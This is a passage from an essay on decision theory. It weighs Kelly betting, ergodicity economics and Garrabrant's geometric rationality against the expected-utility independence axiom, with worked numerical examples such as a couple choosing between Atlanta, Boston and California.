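For the coin, G = √1.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times her starting wealth, but median wealth is about half a percent of her starting wealth. Only about 14% of players would finish ahead, and a few enormous fortunes produce the high average.

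Some writers conclude that a rational person should maximise growth instead of expected utility, and one of them argues that this means giving up independence.

### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes the simplest case, a coin toss that doubles the stake on heads and loses it on tails. If heads has probability p, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her wealth.

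Staking a fraction f multiplies her wealth by 1 + f if she wins and 1 − f if she loses. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), which is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), or f = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of heads, she should stake 20% of her wealth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses the same example.

| Share of wealth staked | Average factor per toss | Geometric expectation |
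|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.015 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.020 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but typical growth peaks at a stake of 20%. Someone who stakes 40% slowly loses money, even though the bet favours her. For the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%, typical growth is highest, at 0.6% per toss, when one stakes a quarter of one's wealth each time.

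The long-run theorem follows from the law of large numbers. Each round adds the logarithm of its growth factor to the logarithm of wealth, so over many rounds the average addition approaches its expected value. Someone who maximises that expected value will "with probability one, asymptotically outperform" anyone whose strategy is significantly different (Ross 1999).

The Kelly gambler can take a long time to pull ahead. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 10% still has about a 30% chance of being ahead of the Kelly gambler, and after 1,000 tosses about a 6% chance. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that this takes longest with risky investments, such as many business ventures.

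Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule and lists further advantages, such as maximising median wealth and minimising the time needed to reach large, distant goals. Ziemba also admits that the rule recommends extremely large bets when the odds are very good. For example, a Kelly gambler with a 99% chance of doubling her stake bets 98% of her wealth.

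### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted the theorem but denied that everyone should therefore invest to maximise the geometric mean. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (Samuelson 1971) rejects the belief that doing so at each stage also maximises, or nearly maximises, the expected utility of final wealth.

A teaching handout from Fight Finance gives his example of an investment that turns each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability. Its geometric expectation is √(2.70 × 0.30) = 0.9, so it typically loses 10% a round. Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her wealth, and she must invest either everything or nothing. Investing everything multiplies her expected utility by (√2.70 + √0.30)/2 ≈ 1.095 each round, so she prefers it however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, her median wealth is less than 0.003% of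 what she started with.

She knows this and has not miscalculated. To her, the rare sequences that make her immensely rich outweigh the likely ruin. The long-run theorem shows who will usually be ahead, but how much she should care about the other cases depends on her utility function.

The unlikely result can also be a loss. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the 1963 paper about the colleague who would accept a hundred bets, Samuelson warns that a virtually certain gain isn't completely certain, and that the improbable loss would be very great. He later concedes, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, that someone who maximises growth will beat him with a probability that approaches one, but says that his own choices follow his tastes for risk.

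His logic is sound. Still, few people would envy the square-root investor, and her example casts as much doubt on that utility function for vast fortunes as on the Kelly rule. The rule remains good advice for people who value wealth in roughly the way it assumes.

### Growth as expected utility

Taking the logarithm of the geometric expectation gives

ln G = p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + … + pₙ ln xₙ,

which is the expected logarithm of wealth. A larger G always means a larger ln G, so the two rank lotteries identically. A Kelly gambler is therefore an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and she satisfies independence. The common part of two mixtures cancels when we divide one geometric expectation by the other:

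G(pA + (1−p)C) / G(pB + (1−p)C) = [G(A)/G(B)]^p.

The ratio is above 1 exactly when G(A) is larger than G(B), whatever C is.

A concern for growth therefore can't explain Allais's choices. A Kelly gambler with more than about ten cents takes the riskier option in both problems, and one with less takes the safer option in both.

The same reasoning applies to an agent who maximises the geometric expectation of a single positive utility function u. Such an agent maximises expected utility with ln u as the utility function. But u then needs a meaningful zero point, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. An even chance of utilities 1 and 4 has a geometric expectation of 2, less than a guaranteed 2.2. Adding 10 to every utility raises the gamble's geometric expectation to about 12.4, more than the guaranteed 12.2.

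A utility of zero causes a different problem, a violation of continuity. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 4, 2 and 0. Any chance of C, however small, makes the geometric expectation zero, so no mixture of A and C is better than B. Refusing any chance of death for a second candy bar violates continuity in the same way.

If the agent applies the formula literally, she also violates the strong version of independence. She prefers A to B but is indifferent once each is mixed with C, because both mixtures are worth zero. She still satisfies the weak version, because she never reverses a preference. She can satisfy the strong version too if she adds a tie-breaking rule. She first minimises the chance of a zero, then, among lotteries with the same chance of a zero, maximises the expected logarithm over the remaining outcomes. She then violates only continuity, and Gustafsson finds only "almost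 a money-pump argument" against violating continuity.

### Choosing the function from the dynamics

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues, who call their programme ergodicity economics, want to use the way people's wealth changes over time to derive the function they should average. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value, which is its average over many parallel copies of the situation. Wealth under the repeated coin toss isn't ergodic, since the average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round while each gambler's wealth typically shrinks by 5% a round.

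Peters first applied this idea to an old puzzle about a gamble with infinite expected winnings, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. His solution is mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, but he justifies the logarithm by growth over time, without assuming anything about how much people enjoy money.

Peters and Adamou (2018) generalise the method in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. Their agent picks the option that will almost certainly leave her richer than the alternative if she waits long enough. To identify that option, they look for a function v of wealth whose random changes have the same distribution in every period. Maximising the expected change in v then maximises long-run growth.

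- If wealth rises and falls by amounts that don't depend on how rich the agent is, v is wealth itself.
- If it changes by percentages, v is the logarithm.
- If the fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth, v is the square root.

In general, the slope of v at any level of wealth is inversely proportional to the size of the fluctuations there. An extra dollar adds a tenth as much to v where a typical swing is $1,000 as where it is $100. Such a function exists only for processes in which the average growth of wealth is also related to the fluctuations in a particular way.

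An agent who has $100 and maximises long-run growth will accept a coin toss that wins $50 or loses $40 if the stakes stay the same each time she plays. She will refuse the toss if she must keep playing and the stakes are instead 50% and 40% of her current wealth. These choices need not violate expected utility theory, although Peters and Adamou say they would be "irrational" under it. A VNM agent can rank lotteries over her final wealth, and the two ways of repeating the toss produce different lotteries.

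Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, uses the theory to supply utilities for games. He says that whether to accept a single toss can't be answered without knowing how the player's wealth will develop afterwards. He shows that when a suitable function exists for each player and all amounts are positive, the equilibria among growth maximisers are exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game with those functions as utilities. So once the dynamics are given, the theory provides a utility function and leaves the rest of expected utility theory unchanged.

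### Criticism of the programme

A standard investment problem shows that Peters and Adamou go too far when they claim that an expected-utility maximiser is certain to lose utility over time unless her utility function matches the dynamics. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) compares two rules for dividing wealth between a safe asset with return r and stocks with expected return μ and volatility σ. Growth is highest when the investor puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth into stocks. An expected-utility maximiser with a common type of utility function invests the fraction (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her risk aversion and γ = 1 gives logarithmic utility.

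Suppose shares return an average of 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20%. The growth maximiser borrows to invest 125% of her wealth in shares, and in the long run her wealth grows 3.1 points a year faster than the safe asset. An investor with γ = 2.5 invests 50%, and her wealth grows 2 points a year faster than the safe asset, with much smaller swings. She will almost certainly end up poorer than the growth maximiser, but she doesn't lose wealth or utility over time.

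Toda mainly objects that the programme has produced few testable implications. He asks how it would advise someone who earns, saves and spends over three periods of life, a problem that economists routinely solve. The question is fair, because a person who only wanted her wealth to grow would have no reason to spend any of it. But Toda himself describes the formula for investing in shares as a testable implication, so calling the programme "pseudoscience" seems an exaggeration.

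Peters and Adamou answer part of this in a version of their paper dated September 2026. They say the theory is falsifiable because it predicts that people will behave as if they had a different utility function when the dynamics change. They also show that the match with expected utility extends beyond the logarithm, because any suitably smooth, increasing utility function is the right one for some dynamics.

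Their main evidence is an experiment by the neurobiologist Oliver Hulme and his colleagues, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when their wealth changed by multiplication and roughly linear utility when it changed by addition. Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) reports an objection by the economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang that the results should be compared with expected utility over several periods. This matters because a person with one fixed utility function for final wealth may also bet differently when the dynamics change, so a change in betting alone doesn't favour Peters's theory.

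### The dispute over independence

Ihor's LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (online by March 2026) argues that an agent who follows Peters's theory violates independence and yet can't be exploited. He reasons that the function she averages depends on the dynamics, whereas independence forbids preferences that depend on context. He says she escapes money pumps because she evaluates her whole future at once and keeps to her plan, which makes her a resolute chooser.

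One commenter replied that an agent can change her policy without changing her preferences. Someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth also bets differently when her situation changes. If she has $100, she refuses a single coin toss that would win her $50 or lose her $40, but she accepts it if she has more than $200. Ihor answered that the two agents differ, because with fixed stakes Peters's agent values each dollar equally, however little money she has.

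He is right that they differ, but the commenter doubted that counting money at face value serves growth when the bets are large. If the agent starts with $100 and accepts the toss every time, she has more than a 60% chance of eventually being unable to cover the next loss. The difference doesn't violate independence, because an agent who counts money at face value and one who uses the logarithm are both VNM agents.

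To show a violation, Ihor needs one agent whose preference between A and B reverses when the common part of two mixtures changes. In the comments, he suggests that this can happen when the common part is a process C. If wealth multiplies under C, he says, the agent evaluates the entire mixture using the logarithm of wealth and may prefer A. If wealth adds under C, she uses wealth itself and may prefer B. This would violate independence, but it doesn't follow from Peters and Adamou's method. C happens only if A and B do not, so an agent who gets A or B never experiences C's dynamics.

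The appeal to resolute choice has a similar gap. As another commenter pointed out, agents who satisfy independence also keep to their plans. Ihor would have to describe a case in which the agent follows her plan even though she would choose differently if she reconsidered her remaining options. Kelly betting is not such a case, because a gambler who reconsiders after every toss makes the same bets as one who planned every stake in advance.

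Ihor also claims that growth explains why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown odds. For a bet that stakes a fraction f of wealth with probability p of winning, he gives the growth rate as p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). He says this is concave in p, so uncertainty about p lowers average growth. But for a fixed stake the formula is linear in p. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, average growth is the same as with a known 50%. A bettor who knew the odds could adjust her stake, so she has a reason to value information about the urn, but this doesn't give her a reason to reject the bet on black when she would accept the same stake on red.

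Lawson's axioms for Peters's theory include one called independence, but his mixtures are portfolios that hold both assets at once. A growth maximiser who rebalances her portfolio every round can violate a condition of that kind without violating the expected-utility axiom. Let A be cash, B the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%, and C the same coin with heads and tails reversed. She prefers A to B. But she also prefers holding half her wealth in B and half in C, which gains exactly 5% every round, to holding half in A and half in C, which has typical growth of zero. She benefits from C because she owns it together with B. In the expected-utility axiom's mixtures she gets only one of them, so Samuelson's point about mutually exclusive results applies.

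A third commenter thought the theory violates completeness instead, because no single function makes both additive and multiplicative lotteries ergodic. Ihor replied that one uses a different function for each. The results are then in different units, such as $5 a round and 3% a round. Peters and Adamou's basic criterion can still compare them, since steady growth of 3% a round eventually overtakes steady growth of $5 a round.

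The criterion can't compare every pair of options, however. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether someone's wealth will grow by 5% or by 1% a year for ever, and the alternative is a certain 3%. Each option has an even chance of being ahead in the long run, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring the long-run growth rate to equal its expected value, but the independence axiom is about such mixtures. An agent who relies on the criterion alone prefers a certain 5% to a certain 3%, yet has no preference once each is mixed half and half with 1%.

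She therefore fails the strong version of independence, though not in the way Ihor describes. She never prefers the mixture with 3%, and Gustafsson's first pump needs a reversal of that kind, so it can't exploit her even if she isn't resolute. She also has no reason to withhold a preference, because the mixture with 5% gives her a better chance of fast growth and no greater chance of slow growth. The missing preference therefore looks like a gap in the criterion.

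## What is geometric rationality, and does its case against independence succeed?

A Kelly gambler satisfies independence because she uses the same kind of average throughout. Scott Garrabrant's rule instead takes the ordinary average of a lottery's possible results for each person, or each part of a person, and then takes the geometric average across those people or parts. Like Diamond's mother, an agent who follows this rule can prefer a coin toss between two options to either option alone.

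In *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight LessWrong posts, Garrabrant (2022) uses the term "geometric rationality" for methods that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of "natural features" of the world or the self. He lists Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, more tentatively, Bayesian updating. His case against independence comes mainly from Nash bargaining.

### Nash bargaining

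John Nash's bargaining solution is the agreement between two people that gives the largest product of their gains. Each person's gain is their expected utility from the agreement minus what they would get if they agreed on nothing. Agreements that leave either person worse off than no agreement are excluded. The arbitrary unit chosen for each person's utility doesn't affect the result, since multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten.

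Garrabrant compares the product with two other ways of choosing on everyone's behalf. A utilitarian maximises the weighted average of people's expected utilities, which requires weights and a common unit. An egalitarian maximises the lowest expected utility, which requires a common unit and a zero point for each person. Someone whose utilities are huge numbers can dominate the average, and someone whose utilities are tiny can dominate the minimum. The weighted product requires weights and zero points, but no common unit.

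He also proves that, for some choice of units, the utilitarian and the egalitarian both accept the option with the largest product. The married couple in his example, Alice and Bob, can illustrate this. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Suppose Atlanta is worth 0.6 to her and 0.2 to him, and Boston is worth 0.3 to her and 0.6 to him. If they can decide by tossing a biased coin, a 25% chance of Atlanta gives the highest product, with 0.375 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. We can then rescale each person's units so that these values both count as 1.

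| Option | Bob | Alice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Boston | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 25% Atlanta, 75% Boston | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No option has an average above 1, so a utilitarian has no objection to the coin. An egalitarian prefers the coin, because choosing either city outright leaves someone below 1.

The general proof uses the same change of units. Suppose some other option had an average utility above 1. Mixing a small chance of it into the option with the largest product would raise average utility. Near 1, the logarithm rises as fast as utility, so the average logarithm would rise too. But the option with the largest product already has the highest average logarithm, so no other option can have an average utility above 1.

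Still, the two sides don't fully agree. The utilitarian would be just as happy with either city, so only the egalitarian has a reason to toss the coin.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a way of choosing repeatedly between actions while still learning how rewarding they are. The agent has several hypotheses about the rewards and assigns each a probability. In every round, it picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that is best under it. If the left arm of a slot machine is best under hypotheses with a total probability of 70%, the agent has a 70% chance of pulling the left arm.

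*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, one of the posts in the sequence, derives this rule from a geometric mean. Let q be the probability of pulling the left arm. The ordinary average chance of taking the best action is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. The geometric average is

q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3,

which is highest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7.

The benefit is that the agent keeps learning. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes the best action. An agent that maximises expected reward one round at a time may avoid that action forever and never find out that there are no wolves. An agent using Thompson sampling sometimes takes it, and the false hypothesis loses probability each time no wolves appear. If the true hypothesis had some probability to begin with, the chance that the agent takes the best action approaches one.

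A commenter on the post gives an example where Thompson sampling does badly. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. Passing is clearly sensible, since a guess is worth barely more than 1 on average. But if each combination is a separate hypothesis, passing is not the best action under any of them, so Thompson sampling always guesses. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025), the method has solid theoretical guarantees, but exactly how it balances exploring against using what one knows "remains a mystery".

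The success of Thompson sampling is not evidence against independence. An expected-utility maximiser who cares about later rounds also has a reason to explore, because what she learns will improve her later choices. Thompson sampling matters to Garrabrant's theory because it has the same two levels as Nash bargaining. The agent averages rewards arithmetically within each hypothesis to find the best action, then averages geometrically across hypotheses. In Nash bargaining, people take the place of hypotheses.

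Garrabrant calls the line between the two levels the boundary between arithmetic and geometric means. The agent treats everything inside the boundary as one party and accepts losses to some parts if the total gains. One enormous utility can outweigh everything else if the boundary is too wide, but if it is too narrow, the agent spreads its efforts in proportion to every small concern and never maximises anything.

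### The formal model

For his argument about the axioms, Garrabrant gives a provisional definition. An agent has several utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and weights that add up to one. She ranks lotteries by

V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ,

where EU₁(L) is the lottery's expected utility under the first function and w₁ is that function's weight. With a single utility function, this is expected-utility theory, so every VNM agent whose utilities fit the range also satisfies the definition.

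The ranking is complete and transitive because every lottery gets a number. With finitely many utility functions, it is also continuous, even when some outcomes have zero utility. The Kelly rule makes a lottery worthless if there is any chance of ruin, but Garrabrant's model takes the ordinary average before the geometric one, so a small chance of zero utility lowers an expected utility only slightly. The agent also respects unanimity, since V rises when every expected utility rises.

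She violates independence because V is not an average over outcomes. The value of a mixture is never below the average value of its components, but it can be above both, so she satisfies only half of betweenness. With two equally weighted utility functions, V² is the product of two expected utilities. It is therefore quadratic in the probabilities, and her preferences belong to the quadratic family of Chew, Epstein and Segal.

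It is the change from one kind of average to the other that causes the violation, as StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, explains. If the agent used geometric averages at both levels, the logarithm of V would be

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ pⱼ ln uᵢ(xⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of outcome xⱼ. This is the expected value of a single utility function, the weighted sum of the logarithms, so the agent would satisfy independence. Ordinary averages at both levels have the same effect.

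### Atlanta, Boston or California

In Garrabrant's main example, Bob may get a job in California that would let him try to save the world. The couple put the chance of an offer at 80% and will hear next week. California would be much better for Bob than either other city, and for Alice about as good as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but suppose California is worth 1 to Bob and 0.3 to Alice, and their utilities have equal weights.

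| Option | Bob | Alice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.424 |
| California | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.548 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.550 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.525 |

If the choice is between Atlanta and Boston alone, the couple choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does well in expectation and so Alice should get her way if the California offer fails. Both plans include the same chance of California, so the reversal violates even the weak version of independence.

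The preference depends on the probability q of an offer. With Atlanta as the fallback, the product of their expected utilities is (0.2 + 0.8q)(0.6 − 0.3q), and with Boston it is 0.3(0.6 + 0.4q). The two are equal when

4q² − 5q + 1 = 0,

which gives q = 0.25 or q = 1. So they switch from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of an offer passes 25%. The change is less abrupt if a coin can decide the fallback. They would then give Atlanta a 25% chance if there were no prospect of California, 50% if the chance of an offer were 25%, and 100% once it reached 50%.

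The table also implies, less attractively, that the couple value a certain move to California slightly less than an 80% chance of it with Atlanta as the fallback. If the California offer were certain, their best plan would be to draw lots and give Atlanta one chance in eight. A couple who think this absurd can say that Alice's weight is too high or that these utilities are wrong, but the theory still permits some preferences of this kind, which independence forbids.

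### When the offer fails

Garrabrant considers whether someone could exploit the couple. After they choose Atlanta as the fallback and the offer falls through, someone could charge them a penny to move to Boston instead. He answers that they would refuse, because they are updateless and still give weight to the possibility in which Bob went to California. He says they should choose Atlanta even if they had never thought about a fallback before the offer fell through, because that is the policy they would have chosen.

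A couple who reconsider once California is impossible will go to Boston, which they then value at 0.424, rather than Atlanta, which they value at 0.346. This exposes them to Gustafsson's first money pump. Before they hear about the job, someone offers to leave them alone for a fee, and warns that if they refuse and the job falls through, he will offer them Boston in place of Atlanta. Refusing would lead to a plan worth 0.525, while paying preserves one worth 0.550. They will therefore pay a fee that lowers each person's expected utility by up to about 4.5%, although they could have kept their plan for free by refusing both offers.

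Keeping to the plan is easier to defend here than in the case of the bettor who turned down a million. Bob has to accept Atlanta because of a job he didn't get, but Alice can reply that she would have given up Atlanta for him if he had got the job. If they agreed on the plan, Bob would also break his word by abandoning it, though a defender of independence can count the broken promise as part of the outcome.

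### Putting the offer into the outcomes

A defender of independence might instead distinguish outcomes by whether Bob got the offer. The couple could prefer Boston to Atlanta when no job was in prospect, but Atlanta to Boston after losing the chance of one. This explains the reversal in the table without violating the axiom.

It doesn't account for the switch at 25%. Suppose the utility of each city depends on whether an offer failed, but not on how likely it was. The difference in expected utility between the two plans is then

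(1 − q) × [u(Atlanta after a failed offer) − u(Boston after a failed offer)].

Its sign is the same for every q below 1, so the couple would have to choose the same fallback whether the chance of an offer was 10% or 80%. Reproducing their choices would require including the probability itself in the outcome, as in "Atlanta after losing an 80% chance of California".

That description is legitimate under Broome's rule if it is reasonable to care about the difference. Caring about it may be reasonable, because a large chance for Bob gives Alice a stronger claim to her own first choice. But the defender of independence then accepts the couple's reason for choosing Atlanta and disagrees only about whether to count the choice as a violation of independence.

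### Paying Alice instead

Bob could also compensate Alice. Choosing Boston as the fallback instead of Atlanta raises his expected utility by 0.08 and lowers hers by 0.06. If he can transfer 0.07 to her without any loss along the way, for example by paying for something she wants, he ends up with 0.85 and she with 0.37. Both are then better off than under the Atlanta plan, so choosing Atlanta for the sake of fairness would be a mistake.

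If the couple can always transfer utility one for one, the conflict with independence disappears. The product is highest when they choose the plan with the largest total and divide it equally. The total for a mixture is the average of the totals for its components, so they rank plans as an expected-utility maximiser would.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much the outcome of Nash bargaining can depend on whether the parties can pay each other. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. With payments, Bob takes every token and gives Alice half of the billion dollars. Nash bargaining ignores the units of utility, so it doesn't account for the $500 million that the first division wastes.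 One commenter doubted that half the money was a fair share for Alice, who could have made only a dollar by herself.

Garrabrant accepts that the couple should maximise the total if they can transfer utility freely, but he assumes they can't, because a permanent move is too big a decision. With the utilities above, compensation fails only if Bob must give up more than about 1.33 units for every unit Alice gains. Such a failure is plausible for a home or a career, and more so for a kidney that two patients need. But the argument then applies only to goods that people cannot divide and losses they cannot make up.

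### One Bob or several?

The couple treats Bob's good luck in one possible world as a reason for him to accept less in another. Garrabrant doesn't always reason this way. In another of his examples, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. She may be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of effort does twice as much good in the second as in the first, three times as much in the third, and so on. If the part of her that wants to play games is a single party that cares about total playing time, she should play all the time in the first two worlds and never in the others.

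Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, because the part of her that wants to play wants to play in the world she is actually in, and gains nothing from games she would have played in other worlds. He therefore divides this part into five parties, one for each world, which changes the bargain considerably.

| Share of time spent saving the world | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
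| One party for games | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A party for games in each world | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

Bob's wish to live in Boston seems more like the wish to play games than the wish to save the world. Suppose we divide Bob and Alice in the same way, giving the versions who get the offer 80% of the total weight and the other versions 20%. The California part of the product is the same under both plans, so it cancels out and leaves the original comparison between Atlanta and Boston. Boston is therefore the better fallback whenever the probability of the offer is below 1. This amounts to using geometric averages at both levels, so it doesn't violate independence.

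Garrabrant could answer that Bob should count as one party because he is a VNM agent who willingly trades a loss in one possible future for a gain in another. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the violation depend on what we count as one party. People who agree about every utility and probability could disagree about whether the couple should go to Atlanta, and the theory has no rule for deciding between them.

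### A preference or a procedure?

Some critics say that a couple's compromise is a decision procedure, not a preference, so it can't be a counterexample to an axiom about preferences. They would call the rule Nash bargaining or proportional fairness and drop the word "rationality". Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. His question is reasonable, because a person with conflicting aims also has to settle on one course of action.

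But the couple can act fairly in any one decision without violating the axiom. Suppose they hand the choice to an adviser who adds their utilities, weighting Bob's at 30% and Alice's at 70%. The adviser values California at 0.51, Atlanta at 0.48 and Boston at 0.39. He therefore accepts the job if it comes and chooses Atlanta if it doesn't, just as the couple planned. He needn't consider possibilities that are now ruled out, and nobody can exploit him.

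For every such problem, there are weights of this kind that make the option with the largest product also the one with the largest weighted sum. The couple violate independence only because they would use different weights if the probability of an offer changed. When the best option is a coin toss, the adviser is indifferent between the toss and its possible results, so the couple need to toss the coin themselves first, as the AIs that want paperclips and staples do.

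*Geometric UDT*, a later post influenced by Garrabrant's sequence, also keeps expected utility. In its example, an AI is equally unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so making them is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while making puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. Each hypothesis also counts what the AI would have made if the other had been true. An updateless expected-utility maximiser then makes rainbows whatever it learns, because that policy is worth 100 on average, compared with 95 for making whichever thing people turn out to value.

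The post proposes a bargain between the hypotheses. The zero point for each is what it would get from an AI that updates on the evidence, so the AI can't completely ignore either one. The resulting policy maximises expected utility for some prior probabilities, though not the AI's original ones. The post points out that this makes the policy VNM-rational, unlike Garrabrant's rule. The method fails if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values, because no policy can then improve on the zero point for both, and the product of gains can't rank the improvements available to other hypotheses.

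An agreement on fixed weights thus achieves much of the fairness that Garrabrant wants, so he needs a further argument for changing the weights with every new problem. One possible argument is that Alice accepted a smaller say when Bob's prospects were poor and deserves a larger one when they improve. But if the weights change whenever someone's prospects do, a couple will undo their earlier plans unless they also resolve to keep them.

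### When everyone expects less

Gustafsson has shown how serious this can be for a closely related theory, ex-ante prioritarianism. The theory applies a function to each person's expected well-being and adds the results. The function rises more and more slowly, so a gain in expected well-being counts for more when a person's prospects are worse. If the function is the logarithm, the theory ranks lotteries exactly as Garrabrant's rule does with equal weights.

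Gustafsson's argument works for any such function. In a numerical version, someone chooses between an equal and an unequal division of well-being after a fair coin lands.

| Coin | Equal division | Unequal division |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 each | Alice 16, Bob 6 |
| Tails | 10 each | Alice 6, Bob 16 |

After the toss, the unequal division has a geometric mean of √(16 × 6) ≈ 9.8, so a chooser who considers only what can still happen picks the equal one. Each person's expected well-being before the toss is then 10, whereas it would have been 11 if she had picked the unequal division both times. By following a rule meant to be fair to both people, she has lowered both people's prospects. Someone who adds the two people's well-being avoids this, because the unequal division totals 22 both before and after the toss, compared with 20 for the equal one.

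This is a stronger objection than the case of the couple who reconsider, since going to Boston at least improves Bob's prospects. An updateless chooser avoids the objection by picking the unequal division both times. Gustafsson replies that she then helps the person who is doing better at the expense of the one who is doing worse, which goes against the idea behind prioritarianism. Garrabrant's supporter can accept this, because for him fairness concerns people's prospects, which were equal before the toss.

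It is harder to say when the prospects that matter begin. Gustafsson argues that any starting point looks arbitrary. Starting with each chooser's first decision doesn't help, because Alice might choose after heads and Bob after tails, and both would again pick the equal division. Starting from the beginning of time avoids that problem, but many people might never have been born, and it is doubtful that a person has any level of well-being in a history where they never exist.

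An early starting point also weakens the conflict with independence, as it did for the updateless agent with the parabolas, because the geometric rule becomes almost the same as adding utilities with fixed weights. Each person's gain counts in proportion to their weight divided by their overall expected utility. Suppose Bob's overall expected utility is 0.9 and Alice's is 0.3, so that her gains count three times as much as his. For each unit of probability moved from Boston to Atlanta, her gain then counts as 0.9 and his loss as 0.4. The couple choose Atlanta at nearly every probability of an offer, as an expected-utility maximiser with those weights would.

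Garrabrant recognises this effect. He answers that an agent may partly control what happens in other possible worlds, because similar agents there reason in the same way. Many correlated decisions can together have a large effect even if each has only a small one. But he concedes that this answer doesn't help much where outcomes elsewhere are largely independent of the decision.

### The parts of one person

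Garrabrant thinks his rule makes sense for one person balancing different kinds of preference, as well as for couples. The person who wants to save the world and play video games could give two thirds of her time to the first and one third to the second. If p is the share she gives to the first, p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3) is highest when p is two thirds.

Dividing time in this way is compatible with independence, because a VNM agent whose utility is the logarithm of that product makes the same division. Neither she nor Garrabrant's agent would need to toss a coin, because time can be divided. The person's choices would reveal a violation only if she preferred a random choice between two indivisible careers to either career, or chose a different fallback when the chance of a third career changed.

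Garrabrant also says that Allais's choices are not always a mistake, but his model doesn't easily produce them. Suppose two parts of a person both assign utility 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $1 million. If she prefers 2B to 2A, the geometric mean of their utilities for $5 million must be above 1.1. Under Garrabrant's rule, a mixture is never worth less than the average value of its components, so 1B is worth more than 0.89 + 0.10 × 1.1 = 1, the value of 1A. She must then choose 1B, unlike Allais's subjects.

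The model can produce Allais's choices if the parts disagree about how bad it is to get nothing. For example, suppose the cautious part values nothing at 0.5 and either prize at 1, while the bolder part values nothing at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.14. With equal weights, 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.9995, while 2A is worth 0.247 and 2B is worth 0.250. So she chooses 1A and 2B, but the margins are narrow and the utilities were chosen to produce this result.

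Fairness is also a weaker reason to prefer a lottery between one person's aims than between two people. Alice can complain if Bob always gets his way, because her own life goes worse. A wish to play video games has no life that could go well or badly, and the same person benefits when another of her wishes prevails. A person may still want to respect all her aims, but describing her conflicts as disputes between parts of herself doesn't show that she owes each part a fair share. Garrabrant gives a group a good reason to prefer a lottery when it can't compensate the loser, but his case for an individual needs a further reason to treat her aims as if they were people.

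### Setting the weights and the zero points

Even if we know who the parties are, the choice depends heavily on their weights. Suppose Alice and Bob can toss a biased coin to choose between Atlanta and Boston. If Bob's weight w is between 0.2 and 0.6, the best probability of choosing Atlanta is 1.5 − 2.5w. Below that range, the best choice is always Atlanta, and above it, always Boston. One can therefore justify any bias in the coin by choosing the weights after the fact. For a group, equal weights are a natural starting point. Garrabrant suggests weighting each person by the probability of being that person, as judged by someone who doesn't yet know who she is. It is unclear what would determine that probability for the parts of one person.

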